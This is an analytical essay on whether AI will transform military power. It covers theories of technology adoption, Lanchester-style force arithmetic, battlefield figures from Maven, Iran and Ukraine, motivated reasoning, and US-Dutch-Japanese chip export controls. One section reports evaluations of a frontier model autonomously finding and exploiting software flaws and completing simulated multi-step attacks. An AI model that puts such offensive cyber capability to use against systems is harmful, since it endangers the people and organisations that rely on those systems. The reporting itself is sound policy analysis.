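In 2018, Horowitz expected the American military to adopt Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, more easily than swarms that might replace crewed aircraft, because Maven threatened nobody's career. Events since then fit his expectation fairly well. Maven became a central tool for choosing targets in Iran, while Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to field thousands of drones, fell short.

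He was less sure who would gain. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it should spread quickly, and being first will bring little advantage. If it depends on secret military research, or on more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders should keep their advantage for longer. Chip controls are meant to bring about the second outcome by making computing power scarce for a rival. But running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so a stolen or copied model could still spread among armies.

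Ding and Dafoe think an army's gains from commercial technology depend on its country's civilian industry, so they dispute the idea that such technology narrows the gap between armies. In 1914, one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. The Russian military had tried hard to promote electrification, but it couldn't create a whole industry on its own.

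To test whether Russia simply lagged in everything, Ding and Dafoe compare its record in submarines, a narrower technology, with Britain's and find a much smaller gap. This is a sensible check, though it rests on one pair of countries.

Ding and Dafoe also estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. The heavy use of AI in Iran is consistent with this estimate, because navies were using electric searchlights and radio long before electricity had spread through every branch of the military. The estimate is still fragile because it comes from a single historical case, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge evidence that countries now absorb such technologies faster. The comparison is also imperfect because some AI systems can act on their own, which electricity could not.

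Neither theory specifies which AI achievement would prove it wrong. When asked in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* what test result would convince him that AI was the next nuclear weapon, Horowitz called this "the wrong way to think about it", because AI is not a single device. His answer follows from his theory, but it also means that no news about models could count against the theory. A fairer indicator would be the time between a model's release and its routine use by ordinary military units. If that fell from years to weeks across several branches, organisations would no longer be the obstacle he describes.

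### Wonder weapons and their limits

Those who expect decisive weapons think AI could bypass much of this chain. Mitre asked senators to imagine a lab whose next model could do the work of a million programmers on demand, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. No army would need to recruit or train them. The "wonder weapon" he described, a first cyber strike that stops the enemy from striking back, would also need few factories. In another talk, Mitre suggested a wonder weapon might instead be a tool that accurately predicts the outcome of complex situations.

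Zweibelson (2026) goes much further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, calling AGI a weapon that exceeds even nuclear weapons and arguing that a country without it could not defend itself. In his scenario, American AGI produces defences that make incoming missiles harmless by 2030. Chinese AGI responds to the threat, and within hours the two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology. He assumes that AGI would quickly master robotics and so overcome the physical limits that slow people down. The scenario illustrates the superweapon view but is not evidence that such defences are possible.

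James Fearon gives the most detailed reply, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, taking the supposed weapons one at a time. If AI could break into a country's nuclear command system, that country could disconnect the system from outside networks. If AI gave an enemy perfect missile defence, the country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities. If AI could predict a general's plans, the general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private. Since nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, an attacker could never be confident that thousands of untested parts would all work the first time.

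Fearon admits he has no answer if AI learns to brainwash a country's leaders. He also objects to assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could then offer protection. His argument is strong against the idea that a lead in AI would let one nuclear power safely invade another, but weaker against the idea that AI could provide smaller advantages. A cyber weapon that blinded a navy for a week could decide a regional war without removing anyone's nuclear deterrent, and Mitre's testimony did mention the balance "in key theaters".

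Mitre also described a slower way AI could shift the balance of power, by changing which kinds of forces win. For this he drew on Horowitz's finding that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine four contests where such a change could occur: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

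ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the report's example of 300 superb autonomous jets fighting 950 simpler drones. Each jet can destroy nine enemies for every jet lost, but the drones still win. The result follows from Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

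- jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The jets would have to be about ten times as good to break even. The model assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at the enemy throughout the battle, so it does not apply to jets that can shoot from beyond the drones' reach.

The MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) quotes advice that American forces use AI to exploit mass, deception, delegated command and resilience to cyberattack. If numbers do become more important, the country with the best models may not benefit most. Chinese companies make over 80% of the drones sold worldwide, so the United States could stay ahead in AI and still lose ground militarily, and chip controls would do little to prevent that. Smaller powers might benefit too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New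 Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that AI, cheap precision guidance and commercial manufacturing have put what he calls "precise mass" within reach of essentially any country.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for a government that doesn't know which of these accounts is right. Under "AGI Rideout", the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, instead of relying on being first for its security. The strategy would be useful whether AI produced a wonder weapon or only better drones, although it could fail against a weapon that worked before anyone had built a counter.

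### The Mythos case

Cyber operations offer the best test of the dispute because so few steps separate a model from a weapon. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Some security experts were unimpressed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Bruce Schneier called the affair a marketing stunt.

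Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the disagreement was partly about two skills an attacker needs, finding a weakness in software and then working out how to exploit it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons showed the two models roughly level, but they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos.

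The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging how serious flaws were, both of which still save experts a good deal of time.

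Britain's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos completed one of these attacks, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. According to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT, the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

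Practitioners also doubted that the results would carry over directly to real operations. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their work. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought governments had reacted more strongly than the field evidence justified.

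Models have improved since these tests, so the results set a lower bound on what AI can now do. The capabilities shown are still far short of what Mitre's first strike would require. An attacker would have to disable many specific systems at a chosen moment, while defenders tried to stop it, and leave the enemy unable to retaliate. None of these tests measures that. A seven-month lead over a trend also doesn't establish a seven-month lead over China.

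Defenders gained from Mythos too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting access, but the value of that head start depended on how fast they fixed the flaws they found. Epoch AI expected that if such models became widely available, successful attacks would rise a lot unless flaws were fixed much faster.

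Mythos is therefore good evidence that AI can change one field before it transforms armies in general. It should make a sceptic only slightly more likely to accept the superweapon view, because someone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology could also have expected it to become very good at working with software.

### What the record of military use measures

The public evidence from actual wars is thinner, and most of the figures describe activity, not success. Steckler collects the most useful ones:

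| Evidence | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | From under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, then 5,000 with Claude | How fast staff process targets |
| American strikes on Iran | More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | How much the force attacked |
| AI-assisted navigation in Ukraine | From 10–20% of drones reaching their targets to 70–80% | Whether drones arrive |

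The Maven figures come from an official at a US intelligence agency and suggest a fiftyfold improvement. But 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 that staff could reportedly process and even below the 1,000 they could process before Claude. The two sets of figures may not count quite the same thing, but they suggest that by then something else limited the campaign, such as aircraft, munitions or the choice of what was worth hitting, and that processing targets faster added little.

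The figures also do not show whether the targets were the right ones. American authorities are formally investigating an airstrike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Steckler does not attribute the strike to AI, but a count of targets hit would include it.

He judges that AI made the bombing faster and larger but did not bring strategic success. This is meaningful evidence against the view that AI converts easily into military power, because America's lead in AI over Iran is far larger than its lead over China. The evidence is not conclusive, since air campaigns have often failed to achieve political aims for reasons unrelated to technology.

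The Ukrainian figures are better evidence because they come from combat against an enemy who jams signals and adapts. They suggest that AI guidance made a drone roughly four to seven times as likely to reach its target, and the guidance modules can cost as little as $300. However, the strikes remained imprecise, every system still needed at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025. The gain also came from small, specialised AI that Russia can build or copy, so it shows that AI can be useful in war, but not that a lead in frontier models would be decisive.

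### Evidence that officials cannot share

Officials may have better evidence than outsiders, such as how an AI tool performed in a secret operation, which foreign networks their agencies have already entered, or what spies report about Chinese forces. Outsiders have to rely on benchmarks, budgets, battlefield reports and whatever figures officials choose to release. Segal points out that AI companies know the most about their own models' strengths and weaknesses, so a new model may surprise a government as much as it surprises the public.

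Officials often have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a flaw in an enemy's software is useful only until the enemy repairs it, so publicly proving that a cyber weapon works might make it useless.

Secrecy can lead people who reason in the same way to different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official and an outside analyst both give the superweapon view a probability of 10%. The official then sees a secret test result that is 20 times as likely if the view is true, which raises the official's probability to about 69%. The analyst hears only that officials are now very worried. If officials would say so 80% of the time when the view is true and 40% of the time when it is false, perhaps because alarm helps their budgets, their statement raises the analyst's probability to only about 18%. If both would support denial above a threshold of 20%, the official now supports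 it and the analyst does not, although both have reasoned correctly from what they know.

Outsiders can't assume that secret evidence about military AI is more alarming than the public record, because agencies may hide failed tests as well as successful operations. Agencies also have reason to publicise impressive figures, such as Maven's 5,000 targets a day.

Officials have trouble checking outsiders' arguments too. An official who reads that armies absorb AI slowly may know of a secret programme that seems to show otherwise, but can't describe it. Outside experts then can't point out that the programme's test was too easy or that its success depended on unusual conditions. Because fewer people can criticise secret evidence, officials may trust it more than they should.

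Published government tests give officials and outsiders some shared evidence to argue about, such as the AI Security Institute's reports on how models perform on simulated networks. But these tests cover only the model, not what an agency can do with it.

Rival governments find it even harder to check each other's capabilities. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only with deep access to a country's military and economic secrets. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders wrongly feared that the United States was close to being able to disarm them with a cyber strike, they might attack first, and Washington could hardly prove them wrong without revealing what its cyber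 weapons can do.

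## Commercial and bureaucratic interests in the debate

An intelligence agency benefits when people take a secret threat seriously, and Nvidia benefits when people think selling chips is safe. Either may be right, but people who would benefit from a conclusion tend to be too easily persuaded of it, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, compare it to the work of a lawyer, who starts with a conclusion and then looks for arguments to support it.

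Observers can easily mistake lying, differences in information and people's choice of employer for motivated reasoning. Someone who is lying doesn't believe the conclusion. Honest people may also disagree because they see different facts in their jobs. A chip executive meets Chinese customers who are switching to Huawei, while an intelligence officer reads about Chinese missile design. Someone who already expects AI to become enormously powerful is also more likely to join a company that builds it, in which case the job didn't cause the belief.

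The remedy depends on which of these is the cause. Pooling their information might bring the executive and the officer closer to agreement, but it wouldn't change what a liar says in public, and a motivated reasoner might just use the new information to support the same conclusion.

### What experiments have found

One experiment ruled out all the alternatives. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident and randomly assigned each student to play the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and they earned money or marks for accurate guesses.

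The students were assigned their roles at random and read the same papers, so neither selection nor special knowledge explains the difference in their guesses, and the reward gave them a reason to guess honestly. Plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, a gap equal to about 71% of the $30,560 the judge had awarded.

That was the gap among the 26 pairs who received no help. In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was $4,676, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who received no help. The sample is small, but Babcock and colleagues had found the same bias in earlier studies. They had also found that telling people about the bias did not reduce it, because people expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

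The best-known experiment in this field concerns political loyalty rather than money. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study of either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Everyone saw the same numbers, but the researchers switched the labels so that half the participants saw results in which the cream or ban worked and the other half saw results in which it backfired.

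*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives one version of the problem, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without gun control, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people notice the 223 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the data favour gun control. In Kahan's experiment, 59% of people gave the wrong answer.

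People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the gun question, they did better mainly when the right answer supported their side. In this group, people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their politics than when it contradicted them. The gap was 25 points among people who were bad with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, an idea known as motivated numeracy.

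The finding, which would be bad news for a debate among experts, has not held up well. Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced it, three that got mixed results and six that failed. The failed attempts include Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017) and Connor, Sullivan and colleagues' *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*.

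Kahan and his colleagues had suggested that such failures came from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro's team therefore tested 2,355 people on gun control and four other divisive topics, using a panel that one of the original researchers agreed was representative enough. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Skill with numbers helped them equally whether or not they liked the answer.

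McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, found much the same in three studies with 2,799 people. People gave the correct answer more often when they liked it, but when asked to explain it, they often gave a bad reason. Training in statistics didn't reduce the bias.

The bias also does not appear on every political topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of it among 1,114 people who answered questions about masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

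Civil servants more closely resemble the people who write export rules. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave a version of Kahan's problem to staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry. When the numbers described a skin cream, 65% answered correctly, but only 45% did when the same numbers described the effect of a minimum wage on the poor, which is worse than guessing. The wording of the two problems differed, so politics may not explain the whole drop. But the staff's views on inequality predicted their mistakes. When the data contradicted their politics, those with the most extreme views were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those with neutral views.

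Jobs may also make people harder to correct. In an experiment by Christensen and Moynihan, having to justify their answers reduced bias among voters but not among Danish city councillors. Voters with a keen interest in politics improved the most, which counts against the explanation that politics attracts stubborn people. Christensen and Moynihan therefore suspect that the job itself is the cause, though they call their evidence only suggestive.

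The studies suggest that motivated reasoning is real, often modest in size, and about as common among clever people as among others. None tested views on AI policy. The lawsuit experiment, which found a large effect, is probably the closest comparison because it involved a personal stake and a numerical forecast. Estimating whether AI will give one country decisive power leaves even more room for bias than guessing what a judge has already awarded, because the outcome isn't settled yet.

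### Who gains from which policy

Nvidia's immediate interest in China is smaller than the attention it gets suggests. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia announced. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said it would ship no more of them and had left them out of its forecast, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Even so, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

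Nvidia's larger interest is in the Chinese market it could regain. By May, Nvidia and AMD had together asked to sell about 3.5 million older chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia also wants to keep Huawei from becoming a rival outside China.

ASML depends on China much more, since Chinese customers supplied nearly a third of its revenue last year, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

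American AI developers gain when their Chinese competitors lack chips. The rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter is some evidence of this competition. American developers might also buy the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell to China. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, defends licensed sales, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both men have argued for policies that would help their companies.

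American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research would presumably earn most if nobody restricted sales to China. But if Washington restricts their sales, they are better off when Dutch and Japanese competitors face the same limits, which the MATCH Act is meant to ensure. A company can therefore lobby against controls one year and for extending them to allies the next, even if its views on AI are the same.

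Huawei has a commercial interest in US restrictions on chip sales to China, because it gains the customers that Nvidia loses. China hawks in Washington favor the same restrictions, even though they want to harm Huawei.

Security agencies gain authority, staff and budget when the government restricts more. They are also blamed more for allowing too much than for restricting too much. If China built a devastating weapon with American chips, Congress would want to know which official had approved the sale. Hardly anyone could trace the losses from a needless ban to a particular official, even if it cost American companies a few billion dollars a year.

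Interests like these can change what someone wants without affecting their estimate of p, the probability that the superweapon view is true. The decision rule shows how, if each party counts only the losses that it would bear itself. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Loss from needless denial (C1) | Loss from mistaken diffusion (C2) | Threshold for denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country as a whole | 100 | 400 | 20% |
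| A company that sells chips | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| A security agency | 10 | 400 | 2% |

If all three put p at 10%, the country should sell and the company wants to, but the agency wants to deny the sale. An AI developer might gain even from a needless denial. Its C1 would then be negative, and it would favour denial however low p was.

Nobody in this example has reasoned badly so far, but having to persuade others can bias their judgment. A chip company can't easily tell Congress that it would keep selling until it was 83% sure of disaster. To win the public argument, it has to claim that p is below the country's threshold of 20%, or that the country's losses from denial are larger than people think. An agency whose own threshold is 2% has to argue that p is above 20%. People who make such arguments every day may come to believe them, as the students playing plaintiffs and defendants did within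 about an hour.

### The missile gap

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, turned this pattern into a theory. In what he called bureaucratic politics, government policy often results from bargaining among officials who each see the problem from their own office. The usual summary is "where you stand depends on where you sit", though this is only a tendency. During the crisis, the generals wanted air strikes on Cuba, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, argued for a naval blockade.

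A few years earlier, American officials disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. After the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that a "missile gap" was opening. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies' joint estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force thought there were about 120, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. By September, after studying new satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

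The Air Force operated the bombers and land-based missiles that a gap would have justified buying, so its high estimate supported its budget. The Army and Navy competed for the same money, so they benefited from their low estimate. The low estimate was the most accurate, and anyone who dismissed every estimate from an interested party would have discarded it.

The Air Force's officers also had honest reasons to worry. They knew Soviet factories could have built many missiles, and until the photographs arrived, they couldn't rule out that some were hidden. Analysts who disagree about AI are in a similar position. They can estimate how many chips a rival has, but satellite photographs can't show how much military power those chips will provide.

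### Support from a scandal

A policy can also gain support without new information about AI. In November 2026, several chip bills gained support in Congress after news reports linked Huang to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

The allegations are unproven. Huang said he did not believe he had given sensitive data to the woman who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and he denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). He told Congress that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws (The New Indian Express, *Nvidia's Huang insists he did nothing wrong in high-stakes Congress testimony*, 2026).

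Lawmakers pushed for chip rules before any investigation had finished. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026) reports that on 10 November Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called on Congress to pass three bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The last would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. The Republican John Moolenaar wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill.

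If the allegations are true, they might show that existing controls let through more chips than officials thought, which is a good reason to track chips. They would not be evidence of how soon AI will surpass people or what an army could do with it. They are even less relevant to the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines that Nvidia doesn't make, yet that bill also gained support in Washington.

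Moolenaar had wanted tighter controls long before the reports, and the scandal gave him an opportunity to pursue them. That is not improper, since Congress has little time and often needs a scandal before it will take up a sensible bill. But it makes the votes poor evidence of what lawmakers believe about AI. One could ask the newer supporters whether they would still back the MATCH Act if investigators cleared Huang. Those who would should be able to give a reason other than the scandal, while the support of the rest never depended on AI.

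### Testing for bias

Knowing that someone has an interest doesn't reveal whether it has distorted their judgment. Readers can better judge this by asking whether the person held the view before they had the interest, whether the view changes when the interest changes but the evidence doesn't, and whether they have made predictions that could turn out wrong.

Nvidia was already selling AI chips to China when Washington restricted those sales in 2022, so it had a commercial interest in the restrictions before it expressed any view on them. Nvidia is not at fault for this timing, since the same would be true of almost any company affected by a new rule.

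Nvidia's record is mixed evidence on whether views follow interests. According to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026), Huang used to be certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons. He expressed that certainty during years when he was trying to build the company's Chinese business, but no longer did so before a House committee on 1 December. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that a leading House Republican accused him of having "recanted". Two days later he acknowledged to senators that smuggling was going on.

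Both Huang's interest and the evidence had changed by then, so his reversal alone proves little. But McGuire, who does not sell chips, had treated the smuggling as fact since at least the spring. *'Willful blindness'* (Schifrin, 2026) also reports that Huang repeatedly denied having had a role in critical vetting procedures. If he had no such role, his earlier certainty rested on less first-hand knowledge than his listeners may have assumed.

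Huang, however, kept defending licensed sales in December, after Nvidia had stopped shipping and removed China from its forecast. If he cared only about next quarter's revenue, he could have dropped an argument that was making him enemies in both parties. This is slight evidence that he was sincere, though it would be stronger if Nvidia had no hope of returning to the market.

Huang's argument that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market implies that, with Nvidia's licensed chips no longer arriving, Huawei should sell more chips in 2027 and put the money into making better ones. McGuire expects a shortage of chipmaking tools to hold Huawei back however many customers it has. Huang's view would gain support if Huawei produced several times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, and McGuire's would if Huawei still had far more orders than it could fill. Huang could make the test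 fairer by saying now how much he expects Huawei's output to grow.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is a harder case. Its interest also came first, since it was licensing exports long before people worried about AI. Under Allison's theory, we would expect such an office to favour more controls because they give it more work.

But the bureau's policy has changed while its interest has stayed much the same. The government tightened the chip rules in 2022, the bureau loosened them for the H200 in January 2026, and the administration tightened them again in November by blocking rented computing time. A bureau that only wanted authority would not have loosened the rules. The more obvious explanation is that a new president had appointed Jeffrey Kessler, who reportedly favoured the H200 sales, to run the bureau.

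Reviewing applications case by case may give officials more power than refusing them all, because companies then have to seek their favor. A cynic could therefore see even looser rules as a sign that the bureau wants power. But if tightening and loosening the rules would both count as signs of that motive, neither is evidence for it.

The bureau's predictions are hard to test. When Kessler argued that H200 sales would strengthen American technology, he gave no measure of strength and no date. He could have predicted that Chinese companies would buy a certain number of chips, or that a certain share of their developers would still use Nvidia's software a year later. Without a specific prediction like these, nobody can tell whether Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November meant that the policy had failed.

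### When an interested argument is right

A view that fails all three tests can still be correct. Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML would lose a lot of money under tighter limits, so he would probably say this whether or not it was true.

That makes Dassen's statement weak evidence. Suppose he would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false. Someone who thought it 50% likely to be true should then raise that to only about 53%. But Dassen also gave an argument, which people can check without trusting him.

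The argument is plausible. A new toolmaker needs factories that will put up with its early, unreliable machines and report what goes wrong. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to do this. If it can't, it has to work with a Chinese supplier, which gains revenue and practice. ASML is also in a good position to judge, because it knows its Chinese customers and how hard the machines are to build. It has a reason to judge accurately too, since a strong Chinese competitor could take business from it worldwide.

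The weak point in Dassen's warning is the word "only". Suppose, with invented dates, that China would make a good immersion machine of its own by 2035 if ASML kept selling, and by 2032 if ASML stopped in 2027. The limits would speed up Chinese toolmaking by three years, as Dassen warned, but they would also leave China without new machines from 2027 to 2032. Someone who expects takeoff around 2030 could accept all of Dassen's claims about Chinese toolmakers and still want the limits. Someone who expects AI to matter most in the 2040s could see the three years as a serious loss, because China would become independent sooner and the West would lose its hold over Chinese chipmaking.

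The size of the effect would be difficult to test. An analyst could compare Chinese progress on restricted tools with progress on tools that foreign companies may still sell, but the result wouldn't settle whether Dassen is right. Governments tend to restrict the tools that are hardest to copy, which would make progress on them slower, and Beijing subsidises toolmakers of every kind, which would make it faster. The best evidence may be Chinese factories' order books, if they show managers choosing Chinese machines over foreign ones they could still have bought.

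## The Netherlands, Japan and the United States on chip equipment

The Netherlands, Japan and the United States all want to keep ASML's best machines, which use EUV lithography, out of China. In late 2026 they disagree about the older DUV machines, repairs to machines that Chinese factories already own, and whether the US Congress can decide what ASML, a Dutch company, sells.

### How the controls grew

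In 2019, the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV scanners to China. It already had the legal power to do so as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members agree on a list of goods with both civilian and military uses and require licences to export them, but each member decides which licences to grant. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less.

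EUV machines easily meet the first test. Immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they don't. For the second test, governments had to use a fixed formula:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The Wassenaar Arrangement's export control list covers lithography machines whose smallest printable feature, calculated by a set formula, is 45 nanometres or less. The formula depends partly on the numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The best immersion machines reach 1.35, which gives a smallest feature of about 50 nanometres, just outside the limit. The formula doesn't account for multiple exposures, which let a factory print finer features. The members could have changed the list only by consensus, and Russia is a member, so any government that wanted to restrict immersion machines needed another legal basis.

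The United States acted first, with rules issued on 7 October 2022 that were meant to stop Chinese-owned factories from making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM memory chips at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND storage chips with 128 or more layers. Officials named 11 types of machine used only for such chips and required a licence to sell them to anyone in China. They would normally refuse licences for Chinese companies but would consider foreign-owned factories in China case by case. Tools also used for older chips needed a licence only if the factory made advanced ones. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could therefore still buy these American tools without a licence for its 28-nanometre factories, but not for its 14-nanometre ones.

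Restricting equipment sales to China without its allies was a gamble for the United States, because American companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking tool but not lithography. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had avoided competing with American firms because developing rival tools cost too much, but a large Chinese market with no Americans in it might have made the expense worthwhile. The United States went ahead anyway, partly because Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could, and partly to show its allies that it would bear costs itself.

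In late January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They published no text, probably hoping to make Chinese retaliation less likely. People who knew the terms told CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to restrict advanced lithography and to stop their companies from supplying replacements for the American tools.

Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment: eleven for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September. They required a licence for ASML's more capable immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, under an EU provision that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

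The United States wanted broader restrictions. In October 2023 it claimed authority over exports of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to both models, so ASML applied to it for export licenses instead of to the United States. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

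### Three sets of rules

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Tools for advanced chips, and almost any tool going to a factory that makes them | EUV, immersion DUV, and some deposition and inspection tools | 23 types, including lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning tools |
| Buyers | Strictest for Chinese-owned factories | Buyers outside the EU, with each application judged separately | Simpler licences for 42 friendly countries and territories, individual licences for others |
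| Is China named? | Yes | No | No |
| Servicing | The Commerce Department licenses support for advanced Chinese factories | The Hague licenses software and know-how for using controlled machines, which covers much of their maintenance | Tokyo licenses controlled technology but has no general ban on repairs |

American rules depend heavily on what the buyer's factory makes, while Dutch and Japanese rules depend mainly on the machine being sold. An American company may therefore be unable to sell even an ordinary etching tool to a Chinese factory that can still buy less advanced Japanese tools.

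A licence requirement also lets officials approve some sales. In late 2025, heise online's *Lithography systems* named a version of the NXT:1980i among the machines ASML could still sell to China. The Dutch had taken over licensing for that model a year earlier, and their officials evidently didn't treat every Chinese buyer as a threat.

The servicing rules differ too. The 2022 American rules restricted components, expertise and advice as well as machines. In 2023 Washington exempted American citizens working for companies based in allied countries, so an American employed by ASML can do work in China that an American toolmaker's engineers cannot.

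### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in the spring of 2026 to remove these differences. The first House version, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would work in four steps:

1. Within 60 days, American officials list the equipment and the factories that need controls.
2. They ask each ally that makes such equipment to stop selling it to China, and to stop selling anything to the listed factories or servicing what they have.
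3. After 150 days, they either certify that every such ally has complied or give Congress a list of those that haven't.
4. They apply American controls directly to exports from the countries on that list.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps to comply.

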